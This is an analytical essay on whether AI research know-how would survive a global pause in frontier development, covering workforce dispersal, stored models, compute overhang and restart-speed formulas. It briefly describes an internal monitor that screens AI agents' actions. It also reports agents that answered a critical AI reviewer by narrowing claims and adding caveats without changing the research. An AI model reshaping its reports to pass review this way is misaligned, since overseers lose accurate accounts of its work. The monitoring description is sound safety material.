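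### What newcomers had that a restarting team might lack

The newcomers entered a busy industry. They could hire people who had trained a large model the month before, read new papers and ask suppliers about problems that other customers were having. They could study the leading models in use. When OpenAI released o1-preview, competitors learned that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length, even though OpenAI did not publish the method. Where a stronger model is available, a developer can also train its own model on that model's answers.

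After a long worldwide pause, no company would have recent experience to sell, and no stronger model would be on the market. The old models would still show what was possible, and their outputs could be used to train new ones. But they would only help a team reach the old frontier. To go further, the team would have to work out how to do it on its own, as the leaders do now.

The examples of DeepSeek, xAI and Meta are also subject to survivorship bias. They are well known because they came close to the frontier, and a company that spent as much and failed would attract less attention. All three were also rich enough to afford mistakes.

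Other differences make the newcomers' times overstate reproduction time after a pause. DeepSeek and xAI had to build organisations and acquire computing power, while a paused company might still have both. The newcomers were also chasing leaders who kept improving, whereas reproduction time refers to a target fixed when the pause began. Old achievements can become easy quite quickly while a field is active. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which appeared in 2024. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from general text.) Better software and published experience have made this easier, and a ban on research would slow the growth of both.

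### The people who could disperse

Akcigit and colleagues provide the best picture of the wider workforce. They matched the names on academic papers to confidential American employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. By 2019, 68 per cent of them worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001, but industry produced only 32 per cent of the AI papers.

Evidence from job changes supports this. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to a company with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those in companies were publishing much less but obtaining about six times as many patents. Patents are also written records, and companies keep internal documents that outsiders cannot count. The findings therefore show that this knowledge is less public than it would have been in a university, but not that it is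 tacit. Whether internal documents could help a restart depends on whether the company survives the pause with them intact.

About 18,000 of the researchers worked in industry between 2011 and 2021. Their median age was 37. After a five-year pause, the typical researcher would be 42, the current median age of AI researchers in universities, and would have decades of work left. Only 45 per cent were born in the United States. If a pause ended the jobs that had brought the others there, some might move abroad, which would make it harder to reassemble old teams.

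Pay would affect where researchers went during a pause. In 2021, the top 1 per cent in industry earned about $1.94 million a year, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in universities. Universities could come close to the old pay of only a few of these researchers, so most would probably look for other industry jobs. Universities may also have trouble training replacements. Schneier and Sanders cite a model based on nearly seven million papers in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than average researchers ten years into theirs.

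These figures stop before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and cover only the United States. They include only people who had published papers, so they miss engineers who keep a cluster running but never publish. Many of the 18,000 had probably never worked on a large language model.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who could lead a frontier training run. The author lists of five DeepSeek papers give a rough idea of the size of one company's core. The R1 paper lists 194 contributors, 18 of them as core, and 31 people worked on all five papers. If ten companies each had a core of about 30, there would be about 300 such people worldwide. This is a guess, because authorship does not prove that someone could lead a run, and some members of a core may know only their own part.

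A core this small would be cheap to keep by the industry's standards. Employing thirty-one people at the top American rate of $1.94 million would cost about $60 million a year, which, ignoring inflation, is roughly what Meta reportedly offered one researcher. If Schneier and Sanders are right that teams do the most important scientific work, the money would be better spent on the group than on a single star. The evidence on inventors who lost a collaborator is another reason to keep an existing group together.

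Ordinary turnover does less harm than a pause because people who leave one AI company usually take their skills to another. Judging by author credits, DeepSeek's core has been unusually stable. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution updated the study to cover seven papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. The number of authors had grown from 223 to 356, but 31 people had contributed to every paper, the same number as for the first five. Anyone credited on all seven was also credited on those five, so the equal totals imply that the whole original core was still contributing. The update used a stricter rule for counting authors, though, and a company can credit someone who has already left.

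### Staffing during the stoppages of 2026

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful answers. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the security of its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

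Security and monitoring work on the same systems would have kept many of the engineers using their skills. They also had good reason to expect training to resume, so few would have started looking for another career. Even if it lost experience as fast as Lockheed did, a company that stopped all its work for two weeks would lose only about 2 per cent of that experience. A stoppage of this length can show that a company can redirect its staff temporarily, but any loss of know-how would be too small to notice.

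## Whether AI systems can carry the know-how through a pause

AI companies already hand part of their research to AI models, and they can store a model for years without losing any of it, whereas researchers retire, change jobs or get out of practice. None of the earlier cases had anything comparable. The American weapons laboratories kept their computer codes, but those codes could not suggest an experiment or work out why a test had failed. If a stored model can do research, a small group of people might restart the work with thousands of copies of it in place of the colleagues who left.

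This argument depends on three premises. Somebody must keep the models and be able to run them. The rules at the restart must allow people to use the models for AI research. And the models must be able to do what the missing researchers did, including the parts of the work that nobody wrote down.

### Keeping the models and running them

A model's weights are files, so storing them is cheap. Even if every leading company deleted its weights, models nearly as good would survive elsewhere, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. A company's latest model is more vulnerable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have stronger models than the ones they release. If a company closed during a pause, its best model could be lost.

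Running the models for research takes a lot of hardware. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median user of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks in many steps, using software tools) in its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of them a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day, which comes to at least $1.75 million over 250 working days. A treaty that capped training runs but left existing AI in use, as one half of MIRI's draft would, would probably leave enough chips for this, but one that dismantled the data centres would not.

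The software that runs a model also needs upkeep. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a Claude model from Anthropic for several days inside a general-purpose agent program, and had to patch a bug that the agents could not get past. After five years in an archive, a model might run into many such faults. A company that kept its old model in daily use would find and fix them one at a time.

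A stored model's training data would also contain nothing about chips and software released later. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), an essay on AI and human skill, argues that AI would be largely useless in a new programming language until people had written plenty of code in it. This thought experiment is probably too pessimistic, since a model can read a manual. But people adapting old training code to new chips would be relying on the model for work where it had seen the fewest examples.

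### Permission to use them

Whether the rules would allow this kind of research depends partly on why the pause began. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the Anthropic paper describing how much of the company's work Claude now does also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If governments stopped development because models had begun to build their successors, they would be unlikely to want models to do that work at the restart. They might allow it only for safety research, or only after people had rebuilt their ability to check the results.

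MIRI's draft would presumably forbid using a model to research much better training methods. Companies therefore couldn't practise this kind of research with their models during the pause, and their teams might have little recent experience of directing them when it restarts.

OpenAI's restrictions on itself in 2026 show how rules can single out the most useful model. On 7 August, after early evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power given to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra had used only about a quarter of the total, so there was plenty of other work to switch to. They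 cover training and experiments rather than Astra's use as an assistant. Still, a regulator worried about misuse might permit only weaker models when development restarts, and those would be less able to replace missing experts.

A regulator might also demand close monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. In a month, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system sent about 50 of the most serious cases a week to human staff. A restarting company would need someone who knows how to operate such a system and judge those cases, and it could lose that know-how during a pause.

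### What the developers report

The main evidence that models could replace missing researchers comes from the companies that make them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

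Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March, so nearly all the growth came in about five months. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. At that level, the model needs close direction from the kind of person who might have left during a pause.

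OpenAI claimed in the same month to have built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all tasks in that range without help. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

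Both companies were reporting on themselves. Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal records, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark results, the main alternative, may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over.

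METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, has checked some of Anthropic's claims. In May, it reviewed the company's earlier case about automated research and found the conclusion inadequately supported. It considered the staff survey that came with the case weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects. METR then got much better access, including internal data and about 15 interviews. In its November report, which thezvi quotes at length, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI.

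Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Readers cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it describes what models add to an experienced team, so it does not show how much they would achieve for a team that had lost its experts.

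Anthropic has also considered a future in which people still set the direction and AI does most of the labour. The Decoder reports that in this scenario a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. A small group of researchers kept on through a pause could then do a great deal of work. The same article notes that human review of code is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the most valuable people to keep would be those who can tell whether a model's work is sound.

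Models look most promising for rebuilding something that already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A frontier training run is far bigger than the studies in the benchmark, but a company with good code and logs could expect similar help from models.

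OpenAI also has some evidence that agents pick up local knowledge. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Colleagues said agents were very good at fixing problems with OpenAI's own infrastructure. Much of the advice at such sessions is probably relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and the agents evidently worked much of it out from the code and error messages. OpenAI presents this account as an anecdote, supported by falling traffic on a help channel.

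### Agents with unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also do the parts of research that have no fixed answer. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personalities language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have drifted away from what a model can handle. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, processors for experiments, web access, $3,000 for model use and six days. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

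The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had dropped these hypotheses after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They seem to have lacked the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned from their Russian visitor.

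The agents also responded poorly to criticism. A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft it read, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research. The AI reviews had already identified many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but they also listed numerous minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important.

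Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Neither question was about training a frontier model. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Some frontier development means improving a fixed measure, such as the speed of a training program, and AI agents have beaten expert humans at several such tasks. A company restarting after a pause could use agents for this work even if they remained poor at choosing new research directions.

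Kirgis and colleagues also gave one of the two questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. It showed nearly all the same failings, so they were not peculiar to Claude. Developers have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some of them. How well AI systems could help research restart will therefore depend on when the pause starts. A pause that began in mid-2026 would have preserved models that were good at engineering but had poor research judgement, while one that began a few years later might preserve better models.

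### Passing skill to novices

A company restarting after a pause could also use stored models to train new staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,000 customer-service staff at a large software company, according to Brookings. AI assistance raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled workers by 34 per cent but did very little for the most experienced. The economists attribute this to the AI capturing the best workers' tacit knowledge and passing it on to newcomers, who learned the job faster.

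This is good evidence that a model can pass on know-how that experts never turned into instructions. However, customer-service conversations are short, numerous and similar to one another, so a model has many examples to learn from. Large training runs are rare, and their logs record what engineers did but often not what they noticed or why they rejected the alternatives. Newcomers could probably learn from a model how to restart failed jobs more easily than how to recognise a run that is going to fail.

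Brookings describes an experiment in which AI assistance improved the speed and quality of management consultants' work on suitable tasks. On a task that was beyond the AI, however, consultants who used it performed about 19 percentage points worse, because they accepted wrong answers that sounded confident. An expert might have noticed the errors, but after a long pause, newcomers consulting a model could have few experts to tell them when to ignore it.

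A 2026 randomised trial by Hong and colleagues was less encouraging. Novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant advantage on the main laboratory outcome. The customer-service result therefore may not extend to every kind of practical work, even when a model can describe the work well. However, models have improved since mid-2025, and laboratory work calls for manual skill, which matters much less in AI research.

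### Skill lost before a pause begins

Relying on models may also reduce the know-how people have when a pause begins. A 2025 study of endoscopists in Poland gives an early sign of this. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths less often when working without it than they had before. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the decline, but the result is what one would expect if the doctors had come to rely on the AI.

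The forgetting model from the production studies gives a rough estimate of how much experience researchers could lose by delegating work to AI systems. Suppose researchers delegate 26 per cent of their work, learn nothing from supervising it, and otherwise forget at the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed. Their stock of experience would gradually fall to 74 per cent of its old level, with the first half of the decline taking about 17 months. On a normal learning curve, they would then need about 10 per cent more labour to do the same work unaided. If they delegated 80 per cent, they would eventually need about 67 per cent more. People do learn something from supervising, so these figures are probably too high for researchers who check the systems' work carefully, but they could be closer for those who accept it without much thought.

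The empty office hours at OpenAI may have a downside of this kind. A researcher who asks an agent why an experiment failed gets an answer sooner, but doesn't talk to the colleague who would have explained it and might have mentioned something else useful.

AI adoption may hurt newcomers most. Brookings cites payroll data showing that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 16 per cent relative to other workers, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady. A study of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms found that companies adopting generative AI cut junior hiring sharply, mostly by not filling entry-level jobs. Neither study covered frontier AI laboratories specifically. If the same happened there, a pause would begin with fewer people in their twenties who had learned from the experts and could still be working when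 it ended.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have a theory of how such losses might spread, which MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises. When people work on a problem, they learn about their own case and add to the general knowledge that others use. An engineer who diagnoses a rare bug, for example, may post the solution online, but gains little personally from doing so. If AI gives good advice on each case, people have less reason to study the subject, and they add less to general knowledge.

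General knowledge also goes out of date, so it lasts only if people keep renewing it. In the model, once general knowledge falls below a critical level, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people learn less and knowledge declines further. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can push general knowledge below this level. The danger is smaller where people share knowledge well, where a profession requires training, or where AI itself adds to general knowledge. This is theory, and the supporting evidence so far is only suggestive, such as falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow. AI companies keep much of their knowledge secret, which makes a collapse more likely in the model, but they can also require their staff to undergo training.

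The theory's proposed remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, so that people can rebuild their knowledge, followed by a permanent limit on the agents' accuracy. A pause in frontier development could have a similar benefit if it kept agents out of research but let people continue smaller projects by hand. A ban on the research itself would also take away people's chance to practice. If a company had delegated most of its work to its models before such a ban and could not use them when the ban ended, it would lack the models' skills and have little of its staff's own skill left.

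## From lost know-how to restart time

Progress after a long pause could be faster than before, even if most researchers had left, because companies might have far more compute. It could also be much slower. The speed depends on how much compute has accumulated, how many skilled people remain, and how much either can make up for a shortage of the other.

### The argument for a jump

Critics of a pause often argue that the compute overhang would replace gradual progress with a sudden leap, as every company rushed to use the better chips at once. Developers would then lose the chance to find the faults in one model before building a stronger one. On this argument, a longer pause is worse because more compute accumulates before the pause ends or collapses.

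Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a recent version of this worry from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. The group warned that chips left unused under an international agreement could make development very fast once the agreement ended. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good", and Gan reports that Bostrom counts a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

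### The search for earlier examples

If unused inputs usually caused a leap, the history of technology should contain some examples. AI Impacts looked for cases where steady growth was followed by a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Its main sources were a database with 135 entries, mostly on cost and output, and 21 case studies of technical progress. The land speed record was the closest match, but still a poor one. The burst of progress lasted two years, fell short of the old trend and gave way to another pause. Few people were trying to break the record, and a better-funded field might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

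Optical cables fit the pattern better. Their capacity stalled, then grew quickly and rejoined the old trend. Work had continued during the stall, but one new generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, so it took longer to arrive and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators advanced in similar bursts, whenever a new design replaced one that had reached its limits. Both cases are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a ban.

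Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved in the meantime and other countries went on making alcohol, so American producers might have restarted at much lower cost. AI Impacts could not find comparable cost figures. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests that alcohol had not suddenly become cheap, though changed habits could also explain the drop. Naval treaties between the world wars are another possible example, because they limited new warships and the United States later built aircraft carriers very quickly. But it built them during a war, when it would have built ships quickly anyway.

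AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to leap ahead, though it still considers a leap a plausible danger. Some of its explanations for the lack of examples of such leaps concern whether a ban would ever fully end. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different sources. A conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would lift an AI pause completely, but it does not help predict what would happen if they did.

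The other explanations do matter for how quickly work could restart. Investors and staff leave a field that governments have banned, and the staff are slower to come back. A ban on AI progress would also reduce demand for chips. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for some specialised chips, so chips, AI's most important input, would probably improve more slowly. Builders of record-breaking cars bought too few jet engines to have a similar effect on jet engine development.

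A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI may differ from most of the technologies in the search. Many technologies advance only as fast as research on them, so no progress builds up while a ban stops that research. In AI the bottleneck might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses. If this is right, most of the several hundred graphs are a poor guide to AI. But compute is the bottleneck today partly because the companies already employ people who know how to use it, and after a long pause the bottleneck might be a shortage of such people.

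### What Gan's equations leave out

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote a model that makes the effect of accumulated compute precise. It describes a company moving from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at this speed:

speed = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^0.5

- *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months.
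- *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, normally one half.
- *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is with the help of a model of capability *F*. It is ten times as high at the end as at the start.

The exponent of 0.5 means that four times as much compute doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. The 18-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan assumed the exponent. The results therefore illustrate a scenario and do not predict a date.

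A company that starts a year late has four times as much compute. It can follow the same path it would have started on a year earlier, but with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or serving customers. After a three-year delay, it would have 64 times as much compute and need less than 1 per cent of it to follow that path.

A company that kept using half its compute during a pause would progress faster afterward. Gan's equations imply that the climb, which would take 18 months without a pause, would take about 11 months after a one-year pause at the start, or less than four months after a three-year pause. This is the rapid progress that critics of a pause fear. But the company would still finish later than if it had never stopped, by about five months with the one-year pause and 22 months with the three-year pause.

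In Gan's model, rapid progress after a pause can reduce risk because a company that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful AI system in use, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends only on how far capability advances. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by just under 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. A company short of skilled staff would advance more slowly and lose some of this benefit. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if the danger of each step rises more than proportionally with speed.

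The equation has no term for researchers. Under it, a company that had kept its whole staff would restart at the same speed as one that had lost nearly all of it, if both had the same model and compute. Gan lists six limitations of the analysis, such as the assumption that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but does not mention the omission of researchers. Gan does discuss a loss of knowledge, but means that safety methods work less well on stronger models, not that people leave.

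Leaving out staff is easier to defend for the period Gan studies than for a pause that began today. The climb begins when AI can already do all the software engineering. Anthropic says Claude now writes most of its code, but people still direct or supervise the work. Under Gan's main policy, the paused company also keeps working, putting all its compute into safety research. Its researchers would still have jobs and large models to study, so few would have to change careers.

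### A second model with two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model to a leading country and a follower six months behind, partly to test the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Both countries in the model stop developing stronger AI, but either might resume in secret. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

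Neither country's equation has a term for staff. The closest thing is the time the leader needs to restart after it discovers the cheating, which is zero in the main example and one or two months in the variations. Gan does not derive these figures from how many researchers are left. With an instant restart, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries for nearly 19 months. A one-month delay cuts this to about 15 months, and a two-month delay to about 11, because a country that responds slowly must pay for more monitoring to catch a cheat in time.

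A restart that took longer than about five months would make the agreement unworkable from the beginning, according to Gan's figures. A country whose researchers had scattered might well need longer. The same losses could slow a cheating follower too, giving the leader more time to respond. The danger arises when the honest country lets its experts disperse while the other secretly keeps a team together.

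### Adding the missing researchers

A simple formula shows how much difference the missing term could make:

research speed = *C*^0.5 × *H*^0.5

*C* is the available compute and *H* is the skilled workforce, counting only people currently practicing. Both equal 1 when the pause begins, so a speed of 1 is the pace just before the pause. The exponent on compute comes from Gan, and the exponent on people is an assumption. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

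Suppose a pause lasts three years, compute doubles every six months, and half the remaining workforce leaves or gets out of practice each year. By the end, compute is 64 times as large and 12.5 per cent of the skilled workforce is left. If research speed is proportional to the square root of each, research restarts at about 8 × 0.35, or 2.8 times its old speed.

If compute only doubles in those three years, the same workforce restarts at half the old speed. The difference comes entirely from compute growth, and 64-fold growth would need heavy investment and better chips. If people could keep using existing AI during the pause, companies might keep building data centres to serve them. A treaty that stopped research into better AI chips, as MIRI's draft would, could hold growth much closer to a doubling.

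The formula also shows whether growth in compute outweighs the loss of researchers. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a share *r* of the workforce remains, the speed at which research would restart is multiplied by √(*g* × *r*) for each year of the pause. Compute that doubles every six months has a *g* of 4, so the field restarts faster than before if it keeps more than a quarter of its workforce each year. If compute takes three years to double, the field must keep about 79 per cent a year to restart at its old speed. If both rates stay constant, a longer pause increases the net gain or loss in speed. In practice the rates would probably change, because the people most willing to leave would go first and chip buyers might lose interest as the pause went on.

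Restart speed depends as much on the workforce exponent as on the growth of compute. If research speed were proportional to the workforce rather than to its square root, the field with 64 times the compute would restart at its old speed, because the eightfold gain from compute would cancel the eightfold loss of workforce.

### Can compute replace people?

In the formula, enough compute can make up for any shortage of people. A small team with plenty of chips can do this to some degree, by trying hundreds of settings at once where an experienced engineer would have guessed the right one, and by running many AI agents to write and test code. Evidence on these agents suggests that compute would replace engineers more easily than it would replace the people who choose the direction of research.

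At the opposite extreme, compute and people cannot replace each other. Each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra chips sit idle if nobody can use them. The scarcer input then limits the speed of research, and the field restarts at one eighth of its old speed however much compute it has.

A middle case uses this formula instead:

research speed = 2 / (1/*C* + 1/*H*)

Here compute can replace people only to a limited extent. With 64 times the compute and 12.5 per cent of the workforce, research restarts at a quarter of its old speed. Even unlimited compute could not raise the speed above a quarter, because the term for people limits it on its own. The forecast of a jump therefore depends on both fast growth in compute and a small team's ability to turn that compute into progress.

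Extra compute could shorten reproduction time a great deal but recovery time by less. A team that wants to rebuild its last model knows what the result should look like, has the old code and can tolerate wasting compute, so extra chips may make up for much of the missing skill. Extra chips help less with choosing between untried ideas for the next model.

All these speeds are relative to the pace before the pause. Without a pause, the field would have 64 times the compute and its full workforce, and under the square-root formula it would work at eight times the old speed. The restarted field, at 2.8 times, would be much faster than before but only about a third as fast as it could have been, and it would keep falling further behind where it would have been without the pause. Predictions of rapid progress and of a lasting setback could both be right, because the first compares the restarted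 field with the field before the pause and the second compares it with a field that never paused.

The formulas leave out one kind of jump, which would be the most like the leap that critics fear. On the first day after the pause, a company could run its old training method with 64 times as much compute and perhaps get a much better model without any new research. But the run would be far larger than any the team had attempted, and experienced people are most useful for solving problems that appear only at a new scale.

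Multiplying the speed in Gan's equation by the square root of *H* adds the same term. If the workforce stayed at 12.5 per cent after a three-year pause, the climb would take nearly nine months instead of less than four, which is still half the original 18. Losing most of the staff would make the jump in Gan's scenario smaller but would not prevent it.

### From restart speed to recovery time

The workforce would grow from 12.5 per cent as companies hired former researchers and trained new ones. Recovery time would depend on how quickly they could do both.

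Suppose each trained researcher can bring one newcomer to full skill every two years. The workforce then grows by about 40 per cent a year. If 125 of 1,000 researchers are left, the field takes 6.2 years to get back to 1,000. Returning researchers could shorten this. Suppose 350 of the 875 who left come back at once and need six months to get back into practice. The field then has 475 skilled people after half a year and reaches 1,000 after 2.7 years.

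The table applies these figures to a three-year pause. In this calculation, compute stays at its restart level, so the recovery comes only from people.

| Compute at restart | How far compute can replace people | Speed at restart | Recovery time with newcomers only | Recovery time if 350 people return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 times the old level | Easily (square-root formula) | 2.8 | None | None |
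| Twice the old level | Easily (square-root formula) | 0.5 | 4.1 years | About 8 months |
| 64 times the old level | To a limited extent (middle case) | 0.25 | 4.1 years | About 8 months |
| Any higher level | Not at all | 0.125 | 6.2 years | 2.7 years |

A recovery time of "none" means only that research as a whole would be moving at least as fast as before. To rebuild its old model, the team would still have to get old code running on new chips and find out which skills it had lost.

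In the second and third rows, the field needs only about half its old workforce, or 500 people, to regain its old pace. It has 125, and the 350 who return fill most of the gap. How many former researchers would come back is therefore one of the most important unknowns, and there is no earlier pause in AI from which to estimate it. The 350 figure and the six months of retraining are both invented. Six months might be too short for people who had spent three years in unrelated work and too long for those who had trained smaller models.

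Teaching also takes experienced people away from research. If they spent a fifth of their time on it, the field would need 1,250 trained people to do the work of 1,000. That would add about eight months to the recovery in the last row of the table. Choosing between research and teaching is hardest for a field with few experts left, because the people it most needs for the first large training run are also the only ones who can teach.

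But compute would probably start growing again after the pause. If it quadrupled every year, as Gan assumes, the field in the second row would regain its old speed in about ten months, even with only newcomers. Growth in compute would hardly help in the middle case, and it would not help at all if compute could not replace people.

### Permitted work

The terms of a pause affect *H* from the first day, because they determine which researchers still have a job that uses their skills. If the pause limits only the size of training runs, most could stay. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 do, and lack of practice with large runs makes each of them four-fifths as effective as before. *H* is then 0.64. Under the square-root formula, the field restarts at 6.4 times its old speed if compute has grown 64-fold, and slightly above its old speed if compute has only doubled.

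Safety research could have a similar effect, because it uses many of the same skills. Gan notes that inspectors would also find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A government that funded a lot of safety work during a pause would also maintain a workforce that could quickly return to frontier development.

Work on narrow applications preserves less know-how. Barnett and Scher expect a long moratorium to allow work such as applying AI to biology and medicine, and the list of permitted activities to grow as people understand AI better. An engineer building a medical tool would keep programming and data skills but get little practice in running a large cluster. If the list grew gradually, though, the pause might end in a series of small relaxations rather than a restart, each letting people practise before the next.

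### A cadre

Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of exempting one highly secure and closely monitored project, perhaps international and modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its staff would have real work to do, unlike the cadre of submarine designers in RAND's plans. They would preserve skills that the work permitted elsewhere could not.

A small cadre adds little to research speed by itself. Fifty people out of 1,000 give an *H* of 0.05, and at 40 per cent growth a year they would need almost nine years to train enough newcomers to fill the gap. The cadre is more valuable as a group that former researchers can rejoin. If several hundred came back at once, they would find working systems and colleagues who knew what had changed, and might be useful within months. Planners should therefore consider the cadre and the returning staff together, because each would be less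 useful without the other.

A single international project would also put most of the surviving skill in one place. This would make supervision easier, but if the project failed or its members quarreled, it could do as much damage as Edinburgh's internal disputes did to British AI in the 1970s.

### Expected length

Researchers decide whether to leave based on how long they expect a pause to last, which may be very different from its official length. AI Impacts argues that the people who win a temporary ban are likely to get it extended, since they keep their political strength while the banned industry loses money and influence. Researchers could reach the same conclusion, and if everyone expected a three-year pause to last ten years, researchers would leave at the same rate as in a ten-year pause.

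Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tests, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. Such a pause would cause little loss of know-how, because most of the staff would wait for it to end. Barnett and Scher want a halt that lasts as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", which gives researchers no date to plan around. A fixed end date would keep more of them in the field, but the halt would then end whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems.

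Governments might reduce this conflict by keeping the pause open-ended while giving individual researchers more job security. A researcher with a ten-year contract for permitted work has less reason to leave than one whose job depends on the next review of the treaty.

### Pay and monitoring

Pay affects who stays during a pause and who returns afterwards. A government that could match the old pay of only a small group might offer everyone else a smaller retainer, as armies do with reservists. In return, these researchers would practise for a few weeks each year and promise to come back when asked. This would cheaply raise the number who return, although a few weeks a year may not be enough to preserve the judgement that large training runs require.

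The type of work funded matters as much as the amount of money. Barnett and Scher suggest steering important researchers towards safer activities, and cite the American programme for former Soviet scientists as a precedent. Safety research on large models would preserve the researchers' skills, whereas unrelated jobs would cause *H* to fall.

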